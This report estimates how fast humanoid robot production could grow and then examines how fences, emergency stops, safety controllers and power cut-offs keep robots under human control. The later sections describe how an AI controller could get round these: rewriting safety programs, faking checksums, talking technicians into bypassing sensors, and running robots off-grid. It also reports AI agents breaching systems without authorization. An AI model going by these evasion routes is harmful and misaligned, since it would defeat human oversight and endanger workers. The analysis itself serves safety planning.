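Epoch uses RoboFab, Agility Robotics' American factory, to estimate the floor space and workers needed to make 10 million humanoids a year, about 600 times the output of 2025. RoboFab covers 70,000 square feet and makes between 150 and 500 humanoids a year, with a target of 10,000. Epoch assumes it will reach 60 per cent of that target, or 6,000 a year. At that output per square foot, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, roughly twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000.

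These staffing numbers look low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at the same number per square foot, the twenty plants would need nearly 800,000. Large factories need fewer people per robot, but how many fewer is uncertain. The floor space is also a guess, because it assumes RoboFab could make at least twelve times as many robots as it does now in the same building. But even 800,000 workers is a small number for the world's manufacturers to find, so a labour shortage in the robot factories probably wouldn't be what held production back.

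### Precision reducers

The precision reducer, a gearbox between a motor and a joint, is the part most likely to run short. An electric motor spins fast with little turning force, but a robot's knee needs to turn slowly with a lot of force. With a ratio of 100 to 1, a motor turning 3,000 times a minute moves the joint 30 times a minute with 100 times the turning force, minus some loss to friction. The gears must also fit together with almost no play. If a shoulder joint can wobble by a tenth of a degree, a hand 70 centimetres away moves by more than a millimetre, enough to miss a small socket.

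There are three main kinds. In a planetary reducer, small gears circle a central one, and robots use these where the load is heavy, as in the thighs. A cycloidal reducer, common in elbows, has a disc that rolls around inside a ring of pins. A strain wave reducer bends a thin toothed ring and is compact enough for wrists and fingers. For each kind, dividing the world's yearly output by the number in one humanoid gives the most humanoids that the supply could support:

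| Reducer | Made per year | Used per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | About 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | About 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | About 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The part that would run out first limits production, so present supplies could support at most about 500,000 humanoids a year. That is roughly thirty times the output of 2025, but humanoid production would reach it in two and a half years if it kept growing at the recent pace. The true limit is lower because the calculation assumes that every reducer goes to humanoids, and makers of industrial arms need them too.

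Doubling the output of planetary and cycloidal reducers would raise the ceiling to a million humanoids, at which point strain wave reducers would run short. The next limits would be torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, each at about 1.25 million humanoids, and a type of precision screw at 1.5 million. These later limits may be too low, because public data on such parts is scarce. Supplies of cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are far from limiting production. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 per cent of them.

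The ceiling also depends on how complex the robots' hands are. Epoch's calculation assumes a fairly simple humanoid, whereas Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand. If most manufacturers used similar hands, each robot might need three times as many reducers, which would cut the ceiling to about 170,000. Denain and Rivière point out that warehouse work and light manufacturing don't need such hands, and that better software has often made up for simple grippers. Repairing machines is more demanding, so the robots that an industry without people would need most may also be the hardest to mass-produce.

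Manufacturers can expand the supply of reducers, however. Reducers must be accurate to within micrometres, which good machine tools can achieve without a clean room. Chinese firms are already investing heavily and accepting low profits. Their factories are close to the companies that assemble the robots, so they can test and change a design faster than Japanese competitors, whose customers are scattered.

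### How many humanoids by 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario where demand jumps at the end of 2027. Companies spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves about two years of rapid production. They consider a worldwide rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They find 5 to 10 million plausible if several waves of factories open on time and reducer output grows quickly. More than 15 million would take unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands.

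Wartime growth rates alone would give 10 to 30 million, so limits on factories and parts reduce the estimate by a factor of roughly two to three at the upper levels. All these numbers assume that robots become much more capable within the next fourteen months and that there is unlimited money to build them.

Forecasts of the actual market are mostly lower. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 in 2030, and Bank of America expects 1.2 million. Goldman Sachs does not expect 1.4 million until 2035, according to Burleigh's *Goldman Sachs says America’s energy sector will need 500,000 more workers* (2026). She adds that banks have little financial history for judging such projects, which makes it harder to raise money for factories.

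Drone production could grow sooner. In Ukraine it started in small workshops and passed 2 million drones a year. In the same scenario, Denain and Rivière think production could reach 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030. Drones are also easier to turn into weapons than humanoids, so the number of humanoids is a poor measure of how much harm machines could do.

### Closure as a calculation

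All these estimates assume that robot factories can buy whatever they can't make. The need to buy parts limits growth by an amount that depends on closure, the share of its own mass that a factory makes for itself. A factory with closure *c* that can buy *V* tons of parts a year can add at most *V*/(1 − *c*) tons of new plant a year. At 95 per cent closure, each ton of purchased chips and reducers allows up to twenty tons of new plant.

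Suppose such a plant weighs 1,000 tons and could double every year if it had enough parts. To do so, it needs to buy 50 tons of parts in the first year, 100 in the second, 200 in the third and so on. Its suppliers can sell it 500 tons in the first year and 10 per cent more each year after that. The plant doubles for four years and then runs short of parts in the fifth. By the tenth year it is growing by only 22 per cent a year, and that rate keeps falling towards 10 per cent, the rate at which its suppliers expand.

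Raising closure to 99 per cent would cut purchases to a fifth. The plant would then run short in the eighth year instead of the fifth, but its growth would still slow towards the same 10 per cent. Raising closure to any level below 100 per cent therefore delays the shortage but does not change the final growth rate, unless the suppliers also grow faster.

The NASA study of a lunar factory argued that closure was plausible but did not prove it. Freitas and Gilbreath explain that a proof would start with a list of every part in the machines, down to the screws and springs, with the number of each. The factory would have to make everything on the list. *Are self replicating machines feasible* adds that it must also make all the tools that make those parts. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980) had already identified closure as a problem in an earlier NASA memorandum, *Self-replicating systems*,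 and proposed a twenty-year programme of development and demonstrations.

### Why chips are the hardest part

A robot company with good machine tools could learn to make reducers, so the main difficulty is making enough of them. Chips are hard to make in any quantity. Chip plants build circuits in layers over hundreds of steps, with features measured in nanometres and air kept almost free of dust. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns. Those machines contain lasers, extremely smooth mirrors and many chips of their own, so a factory that tried to stop buying chips would have to make many other new things too.

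Designers of self-copying machines for space have usually not planned for the machines to make their own chips. In Space Settlement Progress' *Autonomous conversion of asteroids into rotating space settlements*, robots build most of a settlement from an asteroid but bring their microprocessors from Earth. Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement* describes a machine by the engineer Alex Ellery that would at first import its electronics, sensors and actuators. Similar parts limit humanoid production today.

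A stockpile of chips would help an AI system much less if its industry were growing. A supply that would last ten years if robots were built at a constant rate would last less than three and a half if the number of new robots doubled every year. Older and simpler chips, which more companies know how to make, can control a robot's motors, but the AI systems that direct robots depend on the most advanced chips.

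### Comparison with yearly doubling

Given this evidence, a doubling time of one year is not absurd for a few years. Humanoid output is now doubling every six months, and Epoch expects quadruped output to do the same after a jump in demand. The supply of reducers might nearly keep pace with yearly doubling if demand jumps. Denain and Rivière think it could then grow 10- to 30-fold by the end of 2030, doubling every 11 to 17 months. Without a jump, they expect it to double by 2028 and again by 2030.

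Forethought describes the number of robots in use doubling every year, which is harder to achieve than doubling output every year. To double the 5 million industrial robots now in use in one year, factories would have to install more than eight times as many as they did in 2025. If installations doubled every year from now and no robot wore out, the number in use would grow by 24 per cent in the first year and 72 per cent in the fourth. Humanoids avoid this delay because so few exist, but for the same reason they do not yet strain the supply of steel, copper or chips. Epoch's study is therefore evidence that growth can be rapid from a small base, but it does not show whether mines, chip plants and power stations could also double every year.

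The study also mostly leaves out robots that help to build robots. Including them would make production faster, since capable humanoids could speed up construction, make components and collect training data for better models. Denain and Rivière expect this to matter only after the first few waves of production, and their figures suggest why. Factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need between 40,000 and 800,000 workers. If one robot could do one person's job, replacing them all would take at most 8 per cent of a single year's output. But labour was not the main limit, so replacing those workers would raise output only if the robots also built factories and reducers faster than people do.

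The study also assumes that human engineers, managers and workers run everything. This has the opposite effect, making growth look faster than it would be in an industry without people. In Epoch's scenario, nearly all the new robots are free for other work because people still mine the ore, repair the machines and make the chips. An industry without people would have to assign robots to those jobs before it could use any for growth.

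## What keeps robots under human control and how it fails

Robots still depend on people for electricity, network connections, repairs and spare parts, so people can stop them by withholding these. Factories also have fences, sensors and emergency stop buttons to protect workers. Engineers designed these safeguards for machines that follow a program or break down. It is less clear how well they would work against an AI system that tried to get round them.

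### Fences, sensors and stop buttons

*Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, describes how companies usually protect people from a robot arm. A fence surrounds the arm, and opening the gate stops it. Light beams, pressure-sensitive mats or laser scanners can also detect a person and stop the arm.

A sensor must detect an approaching person early enough for the robot arm to stop before they reach it. If someone walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres a second and the arm takes half a second to stop, the person covers 80 centimetres in that time, so the sensor must detect people at least that far outside the arm's reach. If the brakes wear and stopping takes 0.8 seconds, the distance grows to about 1.3 metres, and a sensor still set for 80 centimetres reacts too late. OSHA advises employers to keep checking both stopping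 performance and safety distances.

Technicians sometimes have to program an arm from inside the fence. The arm then moves at no more than 25 centimetres a second, and only while the technician holds a switch in its middle position. Letting go stops the arm, and so does squeezing harder, as a frightened person might. For most repairs, the technician should turn off the power and lock it off so that nobody turns it back on by mistake.

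Other robots work around people without a fence. They slow down as a person approaches, or limit the force with which they can hit someone. OSHA distinguishes between force-limited robots that are too weak or slow to injure anyone and stronger ones that rely on joint sensors and safety functions to limit their force. The stronger robots usually run far below their maximum speed and load. Both types may be equally safe in normal use, but only the stronger type becomes more dangerous if someone changes its settings. Even a robot that can lift only 3 kilograms can do serious harm in the wrong job, such as one that involves a sharp tool.

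The emergency stop is the last resort. Under the standard from ISO (2015), one human action must be enough to trigger it, it must work at all times, and it must override everything else the machine is doing. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* describes three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the motors' power at once, Category 1 brakes and then cuts the power, and Category 2 stops the machine but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be Category 0 or 1, and the machine can restart only after a manual reset.

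### What an AI controller could change by itself

An AI system that runs the arm's program still can't move the fence or the steel block that keeps a joint from turning too far. If the emergency button is wired directly to the switches that supply power to the motors, the AI system's commands have no effect once someone presses the button.

In some plants the stop signal goes through a safety controller instead, a separate computer that can also monitor the gates and scanners. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* tells plant builders to give the stop signal priority over every other command. Builders can also choose whether the software allows an automatic restart after someone releases the button. The protection depends on who can change the controller's program. The AI system can't change it if that takes a key and a person at the panel,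 but it might be able to if the factory network reaches the controller and the AI system has an engineer's password. AI agents reached outside systems without authorization during cybersecurity tests in 2026, so relying on a password alone would be unwise.

| Safeguard | Could an AI controller defeat it by software alone? |
|---|---|
| Fence | No, though it might unlock an electrically operated gate |
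| Steel block that limits a joint | No |
| Padlocked power switch | No |
| Emergency stop wired directly to the motors' power supply | No |
| Emergency stop through a safety controller | Only if it can change the safety program |
| Scanners and light beams | Only if it can change their zones or the response to them |
| Limits on speed, force or position | Not if the hardware sets them; possibly if they are settings |

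OSHA recommends comparing checksums as a quick way to see whether anyone has altered a robot's safety settings since the last inspection. A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from all the safety settings, so changing a setting almost always changes the number. The comparison doesn't prevent changes, and it reveals them only if the AI system can't also falsify the number that the inspector sees.

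An AI system could also ask a person to disable a safeguard, for example by telling a technician that a gate sensor is faulty and needs to be bypassed to get the line running again. OSHA lists pressure to resume production among the reasons people overlook safety functions, so such a request would not need to be especially clever to work.

Mobile robots are harder to stop than a robot arm behind a fence. Each can carry its own emergency button, but someone has to reach it. A radio signal could stop a thousand robots at once if they receive it and their software can't override it. Builders can instead make the robots stop whenever they lose contact, but then every network fault halts production, which gives the owner a reason to switch the feature off.

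### Robots that fall when they stop

When an emergency stop cuts the power, an electric arm usually stays in place because brakes lock its joints. A humanoid that balances on two legs falls over, and the fall can injure someone.

A falling humanoid robot can be roughly modelled as a stiff, uniform pole. If it is 1.7 metres tall, its head hits the ground at √(3*gL*), or about 7 metres a second, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *L* is the robot's height. The speed doesn't depend on the robot's weight, but the energy of the fall does, and is about 500 joules for a 60-kilogram robot and 250 for a 30-kilogram one. A real robot bends as it falls, which changes these figures, but a lighter robot still hits with less energy.

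In a Category 1 stop, the robot could sit down before its power goes off. Sitting down takes time and relies on the balancing software, which may have caused the emergency. A Category 2 stop lets the robot stand still with its motors on, but it doesn't qualify as an emergency stop.

According to Understanding AI, Agility Robotics keeps its working humanoids in enclosures but plans to let them work around people soon. The robots would slow down or stop when someone comes too close, which should prevent many collisions but not falls like the ones that loose cables caused.

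1X has made its home robot light, with a body that gives way when it hits something. This reduces the harm from a fall, but not the chance of one. The company told the Wall Street Journal that families with young children can't join its testing programme later this year, which suggests it considers the remaining risk too high for them. A robot on wheels avoids most of this risk but can't climb stairs.

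### Deaths and injuries

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national census of fatal work injuries for terms such as "robot" and "driverless". He confirmed 41 deaths over 26 years, or between one and two a year. Of these deaths, 34 involved robots fixed in place, and 32 occurred when a robot moving under its own power hit the person.

There were 19 deaths in the first half of the period and 22 in the second, while worldwide installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 a year. Deaths per robot have therefore probably fallen, although Layne did not calculate a rate.

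The records of 24 deaths mention maintenance. Of the 17 that describe the work, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or finding a fault. An accident in OSHA's manual shows how a robot can strike a maintenance worker without malfunctioning. A worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. This caused the sensor to signal the robot to resume, and the robot struck the worker.

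These are also the jobs that people still do in highly automated factories. Automation can therefore remove people from routine work and leave them with the tasks in which most recorded deaths occurred. An emptier factory also has fewer people to help someone who is injured. In the first robot-related death in the United States, at a car plant in 1979, the arm kept working after it struck someone, and nobody found the victim for 30 minutes.

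The count is probably too low. Layne believes his search missed some cases because the injury census has no code for robots and some descriptions are very brief. EHS Today reports that NIOSH, the US research institute where he works, had earlier counted at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. The total evidently depends heavily on what counts as a robot-related death.

Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 injury claims, 85 per cent of which involved only medical care or at most a week off work. One claim was for a death and six were for permanent total disability. Claims fell by 51 per cent over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that safety standards and better technology helped, but they did not calculate claims per robot or per hour worked.

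Only 34 claims, about 3 per cent, involved robots that the researchers classed as "autonomous or automatic", and AI errors did not necessarily cause those injuries. In one of these cases, a worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand. In 202 claims, the robot had no power. Some "robot-related" injuries were strains from lifting equipment or loading parts.

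Most claims had a description of only one to three sentences. In more than half, the researchers couldn't tell whether the robot was in a cage. They put three-quarters of the claims in a "collaborative" category, but that category includes jobs such as welding and material handling, so the figure doesn't show that robots designed to work without fences caused most of the injuries.

Suresh and colleagues also cite 77 severe injuries that employers reported to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, the study of those reports, recommends sensors that can detect a single hand or finger, and measures to prevent finger amputations after contact. A scanner designed to detect a whole person may miss fingers in a gripper.

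These three records contain little information about humanoids because they end before companies made such robots in large numbers. According to NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, injuries from newer kinds of robot are poorly documented. A lack of recorded humanoid deaths would therefore be weak evidence that humanoids are safe, especially while many work in enclosures or only perform at events.

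Errors by AI controllers have a different cause from maintenance accidents, and better lockout procedures would not prevent them. In the tests by Berman and colleagues, for example, the robot dog charged at a glass door even though nothing was wrong with its hardware. The injury records have no category for such errors, so they cannot show whether AI is making robots more or less dangerous.

### Security flaws and harmful instructions

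Security researchers have found serious flaws in commercial robots that might let an attacker take control of them. Language models that drive robots have also accepted harmful instructions, so an attacker might be able to misuse a robot just by prompting its model.

The one or two deaths a year from ordinary robot accidents are a poor guide to how many people an attack could kill. A flaw in shared software affects every robot that runs it, so one attacker could misuse thousands at once. A fault such as a worn brake affects one robot, and people usually have time to learn from the accident.

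Physical safeguards help here because they work regardless of who gives the commands. A fence keeps a hijacked arm from reaching people outside it, but a humanoid in a home has no fence, so whether it can hurt someone when hijacked depends on its weight, its strength and what it can pick up. Berman and colleagues consider it already plausible for a language model to control an arm in laboratories and light manufacturing. Such an arm should have limits that the model can't change, since the model may not reliably refuse to do harm.

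### Standards and the law

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. The current edition, published in February 2025, has one part on the robots themselves and another on complete robot cells (ISO, 2025). European standards bodies have adopted both parts, according to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots*. The new edition includes the rules for robots that work closely with people, previously in a separate document.

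The requirements in robot safety standards are based on safety functions, such as stopping or limiting speed, according to AIPlusInfo's *Introduction to Robot Safety Standards*. In principle, these functions can restrict the movements of a robot with a learned controller without anyone having to predict what it will do. This protection lasts only as long as neither the controller nor its remote updates can alter the safety functions.

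ISO 10218 does not cover service robots or consumer products, and its part on robots does not apply to robots made before it was published. Well over 4 million of the 5 million industrial robots in use were made before then.

Existing safety standards don't fully cover humanoids in industry. BSI, the British standards body, says that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, that the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance, and that the one for service robots doesn't cover industry. ISO is writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for legged and other self-balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public. In June 2026, members were still reviewing a committee draft. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from a supplier that takes part in the work, says work on the standard began in July 2025 and should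 take three years, which would put publication around mid-2028. A second part, on installing such robots, will come separately.

The draft standard for self-balancing robots excludes robots that a person steers entirely by remote control, flying robots, and any use outside industry, including homes and the military. A revised standard for service robots, which can cover personal use, had reached its final draft by June 2026. The draft for self-balancing robots covers intended use and misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee. An AI controller deliberately looking for a way around its limits would not be an ordinary fault or an obvious case of misuse.

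The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces the existing directive on 20 January 2027. AIPlusInfo reports that the regulation creates a high-risk category for AI that performs safety functions. A camera system that recognises people and stops a robot could fall into this category. A model that only moves the arm does not obviously qualify, though the manufacturer still has to show that the whole machine is safe.

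The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the ways a self-learning machine is meant to develop. Someone who later changes a machine, including its software, in a way the manufacturer did not plan, and creates a hazard that requires new safeguards, can take on the manufacturer's legal duties. These rules leave much to the manufacturer's own judgement of how a learned controller might behave after an update.

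The European version of the draft humanoid standard may eventually help manufacturers comply with this regulation, since the Serbian standards institute's entry for the draft links the two. On Novanta's timetable, the regulation will apply about a year and a half before the standard is ready. These rules cover the safety of individual machines and workplaces, but they don't require a country to be able to shut down an industry of robots or to keep enough people who know how to do it.

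### How long robots could keep going without people

A fixed arm that runs on mains power stops as soon as people cut the supply. A mobile robot can continue until its battery runs out. A humanoid with a 2-kilowatt-hour battery that used 500 watts on average would run for four hours. If it could swap its own batteries, as UBTECH's humanoid does in a video, it could run for 80 hours on twenty charged batteries, unless it overheated or broke down first.

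Cutting the mains is the fastest way to stop most robots today, but an AI system with enough solar panels and batteries could keep robots running until someone disconnected those too. A robot running at 500 watts all day uses 12 kilowatt-hours, roughly what 12 square metres of solar panels produce on a sunny day.

Cutting a robot's network connection has less predictable effects. A scripted arm needs no connection once its program is loaded, and a robot that carries its own AI model can keep following its last instructions. A robot directed by a language model in a remote data centre stops receiving directions, but its onboard balance controller may keep running.

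Without repairs, a fleet shrinks as its robots break down. If breakdowns are random and each robot runs for an average of *M* hours before breaking down, the share still working after *t* hours is *e*^(−*t*/*M*). If *M* is 200, 43 per cent of the robots would still work after a week of continuous running and 3 per cent after a month. If *M* is 10,000, 42 per cent would still work after a year. A factory would probably stop long before then because it ran out of materials or had no one to clear jams.

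If people withdrew power, network and service together, an ordinary factory arm would stop at once and a battery-powered robot would probably stop within hours, or a few days if it had spare batteries. A robot with solar panels might move around for months. No robot has shown that it can then make its own replacement parts, or keep a power station or chip factory running.

Space probes can run for years without service. NASA's Curiosity rover has worked on Mars for more than a decade with a nuclear power source and no repairs. But engineers built it for that purpose at great expense, it moves very slowly, and people on Earth still send it instructions.
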